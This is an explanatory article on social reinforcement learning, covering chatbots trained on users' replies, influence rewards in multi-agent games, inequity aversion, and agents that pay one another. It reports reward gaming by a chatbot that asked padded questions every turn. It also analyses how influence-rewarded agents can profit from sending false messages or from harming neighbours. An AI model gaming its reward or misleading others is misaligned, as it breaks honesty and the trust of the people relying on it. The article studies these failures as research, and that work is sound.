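# Social Reinforcement Learning: Training Agents on Signals from Other Agents and from People

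## What is social reinforcement learning?

Social reinforcement learning is a group of machine-learning methods in which an agent learns from what other agents or people do, whether or not they are responding to it. It is a kind of reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error at earning a numerical reward. In standard examples the reward comes from a fixed source, such as the score of a video game, but in social reinforcement learning the agent gets at least part of its learning signal from others, such as a rating, a friendly answer, a change in another agent's plans, or the sight of another agent doing something well. Researchers have applied the idea to agents in simulated worlds, robots, and the language models behind chatbots.

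### A chatbot that learns from the next reply

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) built chatbots that talked with people about any topic. The chatbots drew most of their reward from what the person typed back, so nobody had to press a button or fill in a form. The reward rose with positive sentiment, longer replies and laughter, which the program measured by counting each "ha".

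Reinforcement learning has standard terms for the parts of this arrangement. The *agent* is the chatbot, and its *environment* is the person at the other end. The *state*, s, is the text of the conversation so far. An *action*, a, is the choice of the next token (a word or a piece of one) from a vocabulary of 20,000, so a ten-word reply takes at least ten actions. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. Here it is a neural network that gives every possible next token a probability in the current state, written π(a | s). The *reward*, r, is the number the agent receives after acting.

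A person answers only when the chatbot has finished its turn, so the reward arrives well after most of the words that earned it. Reinforcement learning handles the delay by scoring each action with its *discounted return*, the sum of all later rewards, each worth a little less the longer it takes to come:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten tokens later adds about 0.35 to the return of the present token. When the chatbot finishes a turn, the program appends the person's reply to the text and continues the count of tokens from the first token of the chatbot's next turn. If a remark pleases the person now but makes the conversation worse two turns later, the lower rewards in that later turn therefore reduce the return of the remark's tokens.

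The most direct way to improve a policy is the *policy gradient*. The agent samples many replies from its own probabilities, and the training program records the return that followed each action. It then adjusts the network's weights in proportion to

∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) × (Gₜ − b)

where the first factor is the direction that would make the chosen action more likely and b is the average return. Suppose that replies earn 2 on average and one of them earns 3. Every word in that reply becomes slightly more probable, including words that had nothing to do with the person's pleasure. Over many conversations the idle words turn up about as often in bad replies as in good ones, and their adjustments cancel.

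Jaques and colleagues instead used Q-learning, in which a network estimates the expected return from each possible action and the policy favours actions with high estimates. They had a fixed record of 14,232 exchanges to learn from, whereas a plain policy gradient needs new conversations generated by the policy being trained.

Their first models exploited a flaw in the reward. One component rewarded the chatbot for asking questions, whether or not people liked them. After training, the chatbot asked a question every turn and extended each one to the 30-token limit, in phrases such as "where did you say to me?"

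The cure was a *KL penalty*: a cost for moving a policy's output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the same model as it stood before reinforcement learning. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another.) In Jaques and colleagues' version the agent collects for each token

r / c + log p(a | s) − log π(a | s)

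where p is the reference model's probability and the constant c sets the weight of the penalty against the reward. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 1 per cent and the new policy gives it 50 per cent, choosing that token costs about 3.9 points. If the two agree, it costs nothing. With the penalty in place the chatbot kept to plausible English, but its speech drifted towards the polite and the cheerful, presumably because such speech had drawn friendly replies in the record. So the penalty limits how far a policy will go in pursuit of its reward, and it leaves any fault in the reward where it was.

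The KL penalty has since become routine. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that engineers applied it to dialogue agents well before large language models were popular, and that the reference model today is usually one already trained to follow instructions.

### When the environment is also learning

So far the person has been part of the environment, as if people responded by fixed rules. When several agents learn at once, researchers use a broader model called a *Markov game*. It has a set of states; a set of actions for each agent; a rule P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and all n agents' actions; and a separate reward for each agent, which may depend on all the agents' actions. Each agent usually has only *partial observation* of the state. For example, a robot sees only the corridor it is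 in, and a chatbot sees the user's text but not the user's mood. Each agent's policy must therefore choose actions based on that agent's own observations, often with some memory of earlier ones.

The trouble for the learner is easiest to see with two agents. From the first agent's side, the chance that its action a₁ leads to state s′ is

Σ π₂(a₂ | s) × P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂)

with the sum running over everything the second agent might do. The second agent's policy, π₂, sits inside the first agent's environment. Whenever training changes π₂, the world that the first agent has been learning about changes too, though no physical rule has altered. Take two robots at a narrow doorway, where passing first earns 1 and a collision costs 1. While the other robot gives way nine times in ten, pushing ahead is worth 0.8 on average. Once the other robot has learned to push as well, and gives way only twice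 in ten, the same action in the same place is worth −0.6. Experience from last week describes a partner that no longer behaves that way, and the proofs that guarantee convergence for a single learner no longer apply.

People also change how they give rewards over time. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes a software agent that operated in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community, and learned from users' feedback when to suggest a topic, introduce two strangers or start a word game. Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 such actions. Its average reward fell over that time, which in an ordinary experiment would mean that the learning had failed. The team instead attributed the fall to users growing used to Cobot's behaviour or bored with it, and to satisfied users tending to stop giving feedback. Where a user did have clear preferences, Cobot's behaviour came to match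 them. The team's interpretation is fair, but it implies that average reward, the standard measure of success in reinforcement learning, is unreliable when people supply the reward.

### Four ways for a social signal to enter learning

The word "social" covers several quite different uses of other agents, and much confusion about the field comes from running them together.

The reward can be a *judgement* made by a person or another agent. LambdaMOO users could type a command to reward or punish Cobot, and the program turned each command into a positive or negative number. Such judgements are clearly intended as feedback, but they are scarce. In five months, 254 users gave 3,171 of them, about one for every twenty actions. Modern systems get more use out of human judgements by training a *reward model*, a network that learns from them (often from choices between two answers) to predict how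 a person would rate an output. The reward model can then score any number of outputs that no person has read. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for language models: training the model on examples, fitting the reward model, then improving the policy against it by policy gradient with a KL penalty.

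A person's unprompted reaction can serve as the reward instead, as it did for the chatbot. Reactions are plentiful because people produce them anyway, but people don't intend them as ratings, so somebody has to decide how to score them. Cobot's designers counted a hug as approval and a spank as disapproval, and gave both less weight than the explicit commands. The same difficulty arises with language models. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a language model sort the user messages in a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In about 26.5 per cent of the messages, users asked again and added feedback or clarification, while only 1.25 per cent expressed praise or satisfaction. A message may also give no clear sign of what the user thought of the answer. *WildReward* (2026) grades users' messages on a numbered scale to train a reward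 model. It counts "Okay, next question" as neutral or unclear, and the grader may fall back on the quality of the preceding answer.

An agent can also earn an *influence reward* for changing what another agent is likely to do next, whether or not the other agent approves of the change or benefits from it. This differs from a reward for pleasing someone, though both rewards depend on a second party.

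Finally, another's behaviour can provide *information* without providing a reward. An agent that sees another walk round a corner and come back with food learns something about where food is. Its reward is still the food. Nobody has judged it, reacted to it or been influenced by it, and the agent it watched need not have detected it.

One event can serve more than one of these purposes. A user who writes "could you provide more details?" has shown dissatisfaction, which a designer could turn into a low reward, but that number alone wouldn't record the request for details. Jin and colleagues also use the content of such a message. The model rewrites its first answer in response to the complaint, and training then favours the rewrite over the original.

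### What the study of humans and animals suggested

Psychologists and biologists were studying social learning long before anyone tried to program it, and the field took its motivation and several specific ideas from them. One idea is that learning from others saves effort and reduces risk. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, a review of research on the brain and behaviour, gives the example of Adélie penguins, which wait at the water's edge until one of them has gone in, then follow if no predator appears. Learning from others is similarly useful for a machine that learns by trial and error, since its errors may be expensive. Another idea is that copying should be selective. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites work on prestige in human and chimpanzee social learning, alongside papers on algorithms.

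Psychologists also use "social reinforcement learning" to describe how humans learn from social reward. *Developmental Changes in Learning* explains that in a reinforcement-learning model of a person, the reward can be a smile or a compliment, and rejection can act as punishment. According to *Social feedback enhances learning in Williams syndrome*, social rewards such as positive facial expressions drive learning in typically developing people in much the same way as food or money.

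The psychologists' use extends to imitation, where an experiment blurs the neat line between reward and information. Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020), in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, asked people to choose repeatedly between two symbols, one of which won points more often than the other. On some trials the participants saw what another player had chosen but not whether the choice had won. (The other player was in fact a computer, which picked the better symbol 80 per cent of the time in one condition and 20 per cent in the other.) The team then compared three accounts of imitation. In one, a demonstration merely tilts the next choice; in another, the learner works out what the demonstrator prefers; in the last, the learner treats the demonstrator's choice as if it had itself paid off, and raises the value Q of the chosen symbol d:

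Q(d) ← Q(d) + α × [1 − Q(d)]

With an imitation rate α of 0.2, one demonstration would raise a symbol's value from 0.4 to 0.52. This last account fitted best when the demonstrator was skilled, but a model that ignored the demonstrations fitted better when the demonstrator was poor. The first two experiments were small, with 24 and 44 participants, but the main result held in a third with 302. People seem to turn another person's behaviour into something like a reward, and to stop doing so when the example is bad. However, the task was very simple, and the result does not show that an artificial agent will do either unless its design or training produces that behaviour.

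### The name and its scope

In the narrow sense, social reinforcement learning means that the reward itself is a social signal. Isbell and colleagues used the phrase this way when they called Cobot "A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent". The broad sense covers any reinforcement learning that draws on social information, and the computer scientist Natasha Jaques did much to popularise it. Her doctoral dissertation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *Social and Affective Machine Learning* (2019, though the MIT library dates it February 2020), covers agents that learn from their causal influence on one another and agents that learn from people's facial expressions and sentiment. It also includes methods for recognising stress, happiness and rapport, because a machine must detect a feeling before it can learn from it. Jaques has described the dissertation as spanning "Social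 Reinforcement Learning and Affective Computing".

In 2024 she founded the Social Reinforcement Learning lab at the University of Washington, which defines its subject as "algorithms that leverage social information in both human-AI and multi-agent interactions". Its research areas range from RLHF to modelling other agents' goals. The label is sometimes used more loosely. The University of Oxford's *Social Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the abstract of a talk, includes a technique in which several agents interact to generate increasingly difficult training environments, so that one agent will do better alone in unfamiliar tasks. The other agents help produce the training tasks, but they exchange almost nothing that a psychologist would call a social signal. The term "social learning" is used just as loosely. *Deception in Social Learning* (2021) extends it beyond watching others to include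 agents that reshape one another's reward functions.

Many of the methods arose under other names, and most still go by them. Cobot preceded the dissertation by almost two decades. In between, Thomaz (2006), in *Socially guided machine learning*, studied how people with no training in robotics could teach machines new tasks using the social skills they already have. Adjodah's work on collaboration among machines and people has yet another title, *Social inductive biases for reinforcement learning*. Engineers who train a language model on ratings generally call the method RLHF, and Jin and colleagues call theirs "Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction".

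## How can an agent be rewarded for influencing other agents?

An influence reward measures how much one agent changes another's behaviour, and the first agent can learn to increase it. Measuring influence requires knowing whether the first agent caused the change. If one robot turns left and a second robot then stops, the turn may have caused the stop, or the second robot may have reached a wall. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018; published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019) proposed a measure that tells these cases apart, and several later designs start from it.

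In their method an agent, k, receives at each step

r = αe + βc

where e is the reward from the environment, such as a point for an apple, and c is the influence reward. The designer chooses the weights α and β.

### The counterfactual calculation

The value of c depends on what the other agent, j, would have done had k acted otherwise. The training program can work this out because j's policy is a neural network that takes k's action as one of its inputs. The program feeds in the action that k really took, aₖ, and reads off the probabilities of j's next actions, p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ), where sⱼ is what j can see. It then swaps in other actions that k might have taken, written ãₖ, and reads off j's probabilities for each. Everything else stays as it was, including j's memory of earlier steps. (If the memory could vary, an earlier event that had shaped both agents' actions might pass for influence.)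 The program averages the results, weighting each by the chance that k would have chosen that action, and so obtains j's *marginal policy*:

p(aⱼ | sⱼ) = Σ p(aⱼ | ãₖ, sⱼ) × p(ãₖ | sⱼ)

This is how j would act if it took no account of k. The influence reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy j has after seeing k's action and this marginal policy, summed over all the other agents:

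c = Σ KL[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ]

For two distributions p and q, KL[p ‖ q] is the sum over all actions of p(a) × log(p(a) / q(a)). The chatbots in the previous section were penalized when their own policy diverged from a reference model, whereas here an agent is rewarded for causing another agent's policy to diverge. The robot at the wall would have stopped no matter what its neighbour did, so its two distributions are the same and c is zero.

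Suppose that k can send signal A or signal B, and that j then goes up with probability 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B. If k sends the two equally often, j's marginal probability of going up is 0.5, and signal A earns

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.368

The reward is measured in *nats*, units of information based on the natural logarithm. Signal B earns the same. If k sends A only 10 per cent of the time, the marginal probability of going up drops to 0.18. A then earns 1.238 nats, because it moves j far from its usual behaviour, and B earns only 0.025. The average is 0.1 × 1.238 + 0.9 × 0.025, or 0.146, so making A rare lowers the average reward even though A earns more each time it is sent. As long as A earns more than B, training on c makes A more common, and its advantage shrinks until the two are equally likely. An agent that sent A every time would earn nothing, since j's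 marginal policy would equal its policy after A.

### Why the average is mutual information

The average of c is a standard quantity called *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For the actions of k and j it is

I(Aₖ; Aⱼ | z) = Σ p(aₖ, aⱼ | z) × log [ p(aₖ, aⱼ | z) / (p(aₖ | z) × p(aⱼ | z)) ]

where z stands for everything the calculation holds fixed. The joint probability p(aₖ, aⱼ | z) equals p(aₖ | z) × p(aⱼ | aₖ, z). Substituting this into the formula cancels p(aₖ | z) inside the logarithm and leaves

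I(Aₖ; Aⱼ | z) = Σ p(aₖ | z) × KL[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, z) ‖ p(aⱼ | z) ]

The sum runs over k's possible actions, and each term is the influence reward for one action multiplied by the probability that k takes it. An agent that maximises c on average therefore maximises the mutual information between its actions and the other agent's. Jaques and colleagues expected this to produce coordination. They trained on c because it measures the influence of the specific action k took, so k can more easily learn which actions have influence. They add that whether training approaches the mutual information depends on how the learning unfolds.

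The reward measures how strongly j's behaviour depends on k's, but not the direction of the effect. If j went down after A and up after B, every number in the example would stay the same.

### Two games about sharing

Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in two games for five agents on a grid, where each apple gives 1 point to the agent that collects it. Both games are *sequential social dilemmas*, in which each agent gains in the short run by acting selfishly, but all do better if all cooperate.

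In *Cleanup*, pollution builds up in a river, and apples stop growing in a nearby orchard once the pollution passes a threshold. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) gives the rules in detail. The cleaning action reaches only a short distance, so an agent has to leave the orchard to clean, and the others can eat the apples its work produces. The grid measures 25 by 18 squares, each agent sees a 15-by-15 window around itself, and a game lasts 1,000 steps.

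*Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018) sets *Harvest* on a 38 by 16 grid, where apples grow back faster if more apples remain nearby. If the agents pick too quickly, the apples do not return. In both games, an agent can also fire a beam. It loses 1 point for firing, and any agent it hits loses 50 points.

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) classes Cleanup as a public goods dilemma, in which somebody must give up reward to provide something everyone shares, and Harvest as a commons dilemma, in which agents are tempted to use up a shared resource. Vinitsky, Jaques and colleagues (2019) released open code for both games in *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*, with charts of the reward an agent gets depending on how many others cooperate. An individual can almost always gain by defecting, but the more agents defect, the worse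 all of them do. The sum of the agents' rewards, or *collective reward*, is therefore a reasonable sign of how far they have learned to cooperate.

### Three experiments

Each experiment compared influence agents with agents that learned only from their own apples and fines, using a policy-gradient method called A3C. Each also included an ablated version of the influence agents, which had the same extra inputs or network parts but no influence reward. The team tried random training settings for each method and reported results for the best setting, with five random seeds.

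The basic version makes strong assumptions. The training program must have access to every influenced agent's policy, a setup called *centralised training*. The agents are split into two fixed groups, and the influencers act before the others at each step, so only the influencers can influence the other group. The agents also receive one another's actions as an input, even when they can't see each other. This input alone improved on A3C, but adding the influence reward eventually raised the collective reward significantly further in both games.

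Recordings of high-scoring runs suggest how this works. In one Cleanup run, only one agent had the influence reward. The other four wandered about while they waited for apples to grow, but this one moved only when it was going after an apple. A neighbour could therefore infer from its movement that there was an apple beyond the neighbour's own view. When it did not head for the orchard, an agent that had been cleaning the river could infer that nothing had grown yet. The researchers compare this to the waggle dance of bees, and they saw a similar effect in Harvest. Nobody designed this signal, but a plausible explanation is that neighbours found more apples when they responded to the movement, so their own rewards taught them to respond, and their responses gave the moving agent its influence.

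The second experiment gave the agents a message channel. At each step every agent picked one symbol from a small set, and all the others received it at the next step. The symbols had no meaning at first and sending them carried no penalty. Earlier researchers had found that self-interested agents don't learn to use such a channel effectively. Here each agent had one policy for acting and another for sending messages. The acting policy learned only from the environment's reward. The message policy could also earn the influence reward c, which the program now calculated by substituting alternative messages instead of alternative actions. This version still needs access to the listeners' policies. For most of the training, the influence agents collected significantly more reward than agents whose messages earned only the environment's reward. In Cleanup the best setting for the message policy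 had α = 0, so the speakers learned what to send from influence alone.

In the third experiment, each agent estimated its own influence. It trained a second network, a *model of other agents*, to predict the others' next actions from their previous actions and its own view of the game. To calculate c, the agent put alternative actions of its own into this model and compared the predictions. Because c measures how an action at one step affects behaviour at the next, no agent has to act first and every agent can influence every other. The agent must see what the others do, but it doesn't need access to their policies or rewards. A poor model gives noisy estimates of influence, so the researchers gave the reward only when the other agent was in view. They acknowledge that this may encourage agents to stay close together.

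Inequity-averse agents, from earlier work, lose reward when their earnings differ too much from the rest of the group's.

| Method | Information about other agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C alone | None beyond the agent's own view | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | Their rewards | 275 | 750 |
| Basic influence | Their policies and actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | Their policies and messages | 166 | 951 |
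| Influence with a model of other agents | Their actions | 392 | 588 |

Every influence method beat A3C in both games. The paper also claims to surpass the previous best results, but this is true only if the version is chosen separately for each game, because no single version beat inequity aversion in both. The version that uses a model of other agents, the most realistic of the three, did best in Cleanup but worst of the three in Harvest.

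### Does influence bring cooperation?

Jaques and colleagues concede that an agent may be able to influence another in a non-cooperative way, and that the outcome may depend on the task and on the balance between the two rewards. In their games, for example, an agent can aim its beam at a neighbour and drive it away from the apples. This changes the neighbour's behaviour, so the influence reward c can rise as much as it would if the agent had pointed out an apple.

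In a small extra test, one agent is trapped in a box, and another can either open the box or keep eating apples, which never run out. An ordinary A3C agent never opened the box. An agent with the influence reward opened it in 88 per cent of runs, usually within the first few steps, and its influence reward jumped when it did. This result is less reassuring than it looks, because the most influential action in this environment also helps the other agent. A test in which the agent could shut a free companion in the box would have shown whether the reward favours helping or merely having an effect.

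The main results also need some qualification. In the best setting for basic influence in Cleanup, the influenced agents also received a reward for being influenced, so the result doesn't show what rewarding only the influencer would do. In Harvest, the team discarded every run in which one agent had failed to learn to collect apples, because apples last longer with one fewer harvester, which raises the collective reward. Earlier work had done the same, and the influence agents still did better when the team multiplied collective reward by a measure of equality.

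A harder problem is that none of the ablated agents received an equally large reward for something unrelated to influence. Any extra reward might distract an agent from overharvesting and so leave more for the others. The signalling agent's behaviour suggests that the influence reward did more than distract agents, but it is a single case picked from high-scoring runs.

### The listener who can be misled

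Jaques and colleagues argue that influencing others through messages avoids the problem of harmful influence, because a listener can ignore a message. The listener's acting policy learns only from the environment's reward, so a message will influence it only if the message helps it earn more of that reward.

Their measurements lend this some support. An agent's influence rose above its own average in fewer than 10 per cent of steps, and its symbols did then predict what a listener did next. Across 100 combinations of settings and seeds, agents that were more open to influence also tended to get more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. However, training went better in some combinations than in others, and a good run could have produced both responsive listeners and high rewards without one causing the other.

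The argument is also weaker than it looks, because messages can be useful on average and still often be false. Suppose an apple lies to the north in 30 of 100 rounds and to the south in the other 70. Only the speaker can see it, and the listener goes wherever the message directs. An honest speaker earns an average of 0.611 nats of influence. If the speaker also sends "north" in 20 of the 70 rounds when the apple is in the south, the two messages become equally common and its average influence rises to 0.693 nats, the maximum for two messages. The listener then finds the apple in 80 rounds instead of all 100. It would find the apple in only 70 if it ignored the messages and always went south, so it still learns from its own reward to follow them.

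Jaques and colleagues say that a speaker gains nothing by lying when agents meet repeatedly, because it would lose influence over time, though they allow that this may not hold in one-shot encounters. In the invented case, the lie persists despite repetition because the listener still does better by following the speaker than by ignoring it. Giving the speaker a share of the reward for the listener's apples would give it a reason to be honest, but with α = 0, as in the best Cleanup setting, the message policy isn't rewarded for anyone's apples. The paper's measure of *speaker consistency*, which checks whether symbols match the speaker's own actions, would not necessarily detect a false report about an apple either.

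The argument also requires that the listener keep learning and that its reward reflect its real interests. An agent with a fixed policy can't learn to ignore a bad speaker, and a person may never discover that a persuasive message was false.

The method can also fail when listeners are too hard to influence. If a listener ignores every symbol, the speaker earns no influence reward and has nothing to learn from. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found this in a task where agents had to communicate to add up handwritten digits. With the influence reward, no run succeeded (the confidence interval ran from 0 to 7 per cent). Biasing either side towards using the channel gave the other something to learn from. A bias towards *positive signalling*, which encourages a speaker to send messages that depend on what it sees, led to success in 98 per cent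 of runs. A bias towards *positive listening*, which encourages a listener to let messages affect its actions, led to success in 88 per cent.

Influence has a better record as a measurement than as a reward. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) showed that agents can send informative messages that no other agent responds to, and that most existing measures would count this as communication. It proposed a measure much like c, developed at about the same time, to check whether agents respond to the messages they receive.

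### Later versions

In *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Ye and colleagues (2023) reward an agent for reaching situations in which it could affect others. A robot just ahead of another and moving towards it will affect the other's path whichever way the first robot turns, while a distant robot will not. The reward is the mutual information between one agent's action and another's next *state*, such as its position, given the first agent's present state. A network learns to predict that next state, and the calculation gives each of the first agent's available actions equal probability, however often the agent actually takes it. In the earlier example, an agent that always sent A would still receive 0.368 nats, because it could have sent B.

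The team tested the method on eight variants of chasing prey, reaching separate landmarks and spreading out along a line, with three to five agents. It outscored both the algorithm it was built on and Jaques and colleagues' reward in all eight. The score fell markedly when the researchers sampled actions from the record of past play instead of uniformly. All the agents in these tasks share one team reward, so the experiments test coordination but not how the method's reward would affect agents with conflicting interests.

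*MAGIC* (2026) directly addresses harmful influence. A learned model predicts how teammates' futures would differ had the agent acted otherwise. The agent's reward for that difference passes through a gate that depends on the *team advantage*, roughly how much better the team does than expected, so influence that hurts the team should earn little. However, the gate needs a team reward, which self-interested agents in Cleanup don't have unless they pool their separate rewards. The original method had made such pooling unnecessary.

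Other papers change which effects are rewarded. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concentrates the agents' influence on key parts of the environment's state. *PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) rewards agents for influencing one another towards unfamiliar states, so that the group explores more. *Wanting to be Understood* (2025) rewards an agent both for influencing and for being influenced, by measuring the mutual information in both directions over a short window of recent behaviour. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses control over future states as the goal, rather than influence over others. Each agent tries to increase either its own control or another agent's, and this choice makes its behaviour selfish or altruistic.

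*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) cites the original Cleanup result, listing a desire for influence among several motivations that have led agents to cooperate in the game. Attempts to reproduce the finding have been less encouraging. For *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, Heemskerk (2020) ran several kinds of agent in Cleanup and Harvest, with and without intrinsic rewards, using PPO, a different policy-gradient algorithm from the original study's. He found no conclusive evidence that the intrinsic rewards made a difference, and PPO failed altogether in Harvest.

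Heemskerk did not tune the training settings, which matters because the best influence weight β in the original experiments ranged from 0.146 to 4.825, depending on the game and the version. His result is therefore weak evidence against the method, though it suggests that the benefit is not automatic. The documentation of a later copy of Vinitsky and colleagues' code also reports only untuned PPO runs and lists A3C, the algorithm behind the original results, as untested. Heemskerk helped develop that code, so the two reports may not be independent.

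## How can agents reward, punish and care about one another?

An influence reward encourages an agent to change what others do, whether the change helps or hurts them. Designers can give agents a reason to care about one another by making each agent's reward depend partly on how well the others do. They can also leave every agent selfish and let the agents reward or punish one another. Both approaches have produced cooperation in simulated social dilemmas, but an agent that can reward another can also directly influence what the other learns.

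### Envy and guilt as rewards

The economists Fehr and Schmidt proposed a formula in 1999 to describe people who dislike unequal outcomes. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* turned it into an intrinsic reward. Agent i, one of N agents, receives

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where rᵢ is what it earns and the sums run over all the other agents j. The constant α sets how much an agent loses when others earn more than it does, and β how much it loses when it earns more than they do. The researchers liken these losses to envy and guilt. They got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. If two agents earn 10 and 2, the richer one receives 10 − 0.05 × 8 = 9.6 and the poorer one 2 − 5 × 8 = −38.

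Agents rarely eat apples at the same moment, so comparing what they eat at each step would show inequality almost all the time. The program therefore compares running totals of apples eaten, in which older apples count for less, and every agent can see everyone's total.

Guilt worked best in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two cleaned the river consistently, and the collective reward rose well above that of ordinary A3C agents. Cleaning is the quickest way for a guilty agent to reduce its penalty, because it makes apples for the others to eat. Envy did not help in Cleanup, because fining an idle agent does not make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent among five could fine the overharvesters and keep the apples growing. In both games, greed brings an immediate reward and does its damage later, whereas envy and guilt penalise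 it while the agents are still eating. When the researchers delayed the intrinsic reward from envy and guilt, it no longer helped.

However, the envious groups in Harvest lost a great deal of reward to fines, and the formula shows why an agent would keep imposing them. A fine takes 1 point from the sender and 50 from the target, so in the example above it would leave the poorer agent with 1 and the richer one with −40. The poorer agent's utility would rise from −38 to −1.05, although both had lost points. In a side experiment, an agent that started with fewer apples could press a button to remove the other's uneaten ones. Envious agents pressed it, though it brought them no apples. Guilt avoids this loss but works only if most agents in the population are guilty, because an agent without guilt can eat while the others clean.

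Inequity aversion expresses only a preference for equality. *Social value orientation*, a concept from social psychology, covers a wider range of attitudes. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) describes it as a preference for how to divide resources between oneself and others. In reinforcement learning, it becomes an intrinsic reward based on a target split between the agent's reward and everyone else's. In the earlier example, where one agent earns 10 and another earns 2, the first agent would care about the difference, 8, if it were purely competitive; the total, 12, if it were prosocial; and the other agent's 2 if it were altruistic. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* compared populations with a mix of orientations to populations whose members all had the same one. In two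 games, the results suggested that agents from the mixed populations learned policies that performed better and generalised more widely. A plausible reason is that they had practised with partners with different preferences.

### Gifts between agents

The simplest way to let agents pay one another is to add giving to their list of actions. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put ten agents in Harvest and equipped each with a beam that divides a gift of 1 point among the agents it reaches. They tried three rules for funding the gifts:

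- *Zero-sum:* the giver loses 1 point for every gift.
- *Fixed budget:* each agent has 40 points per episode that it can give away but not keep.
- *Replenishable budget:* each agent gains 1 point to give away for every 2 apples it collects.

Without gifts, the agents became greedy as they learned, and their returns collapsed between roughly episodes 1,500 and 3,500. Under both budget rules, the collapse was just as deep and long. Under the zero-sum rule, returns dipped only briefly and reached their best level around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes earlier than under the other conditions.

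The effect of the gifts is less clear. In this version of Harvest, an agent can also tag another and remove it from the game for 25 steps. Agents without gifts eventually recovered by tagging one another until few enough were left for the apples to regrow as fast as they were eaten. The zero-sum agents ended with the same amount of tagging but reached it much earlier. Since agents could receive gifts under all three rules, the giver's loss may have mattered more than the gift itself, but the zero-sum rule also set no limit on the number of gifts. A version in which givers lost reward and nobody received any would have helped to separate these explanations.

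Gifts have a clearer purpose when cooperation is risky. In the game Stag Hunt, two agents do best by hunting together, but an agent that hunts alone receives a large penalty, so agents often learn to forage instead. According to *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021), a gift from one agent during training can reduce the other's risk and encourage it to hunt. With repeated play, however, the agents may settle into behavior that depends on the gifts.

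### Learning what to pay

Ordinary reinforcement learning is poorly suited to teaching an agent when to give. It credits an action with the rewards that follow in the same episode, but a gift changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, usually over several episodes. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, therefore took payment out of the policy and gave it a separate network, the *incentive function*. This takes in what the giver sees and what the others are doing, and produces a payment for each of them, from 0 up to a maximum of 2 or 3 points. Each round of training has four steps:

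1. The agents play an episode, and the recipient adds the payments to its reward from the environment.
2. The recipient updates its policy by policy gradient, with the payments counted in its return. This changes its weights from θ to θ′.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. The giver adjusts the weights η of its incentive function to increase its own environment reward in the new episode, less a charge for the payments it made in the earlier one.

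The payments affected θ′, and θ′ affected the new episode. If J is the giver's environment reward in that episode, the chain rule gives

∂J/∂η = (∂θ′/∂η) × (∂J/∂θ′)

The giver differentiates through the recipient's learning step. The term ∂θ′/∂η measures how slightly different rewards would have changed what the recipient learned, and ∂J/∂θ′ measures how that change would have affected the giver.

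In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. A player therefore gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose one player, the giver, rewards the other, the recipient, with p for cooperating and q for defecting. The recipient's probability of cooperating then changes in proportion to p − q − 1, so it rises when p exceeds q by more than 1. The giver always gains 2 when the recipient cooperates, so its updates raise p and lower q. Yang and colleagues prove that two such agents converge to mutual cooperation.

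They also tested the method in *Escape Room*, where a door worth 10 points opens only if another agent pulls a lever and loses 1 point. Over 20 runs, pairs of agents with incentive functions came close to the best possible total of 9. Agents with an ordinary giving action succeeded in only some runs. In a two-agent version of Cleanup on small grids, one agent specialised in cleaning while the other ate almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they collected significantly more than inequity-averse agents did.

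The penalty for giving these rewards was often tiny or absent. Its weight was zero in the Prisoner's Dilemma and one ten-thousandth in Cleanup, though it had full weight in Escape Room. Yang and colleagues explain that too large a penalty drives the rewards to zero before either the giver or the recipient has learned what they do. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) is stricter and subtracts whatever an agent gives from that agent's own reward.

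### Punishing what the group punishes

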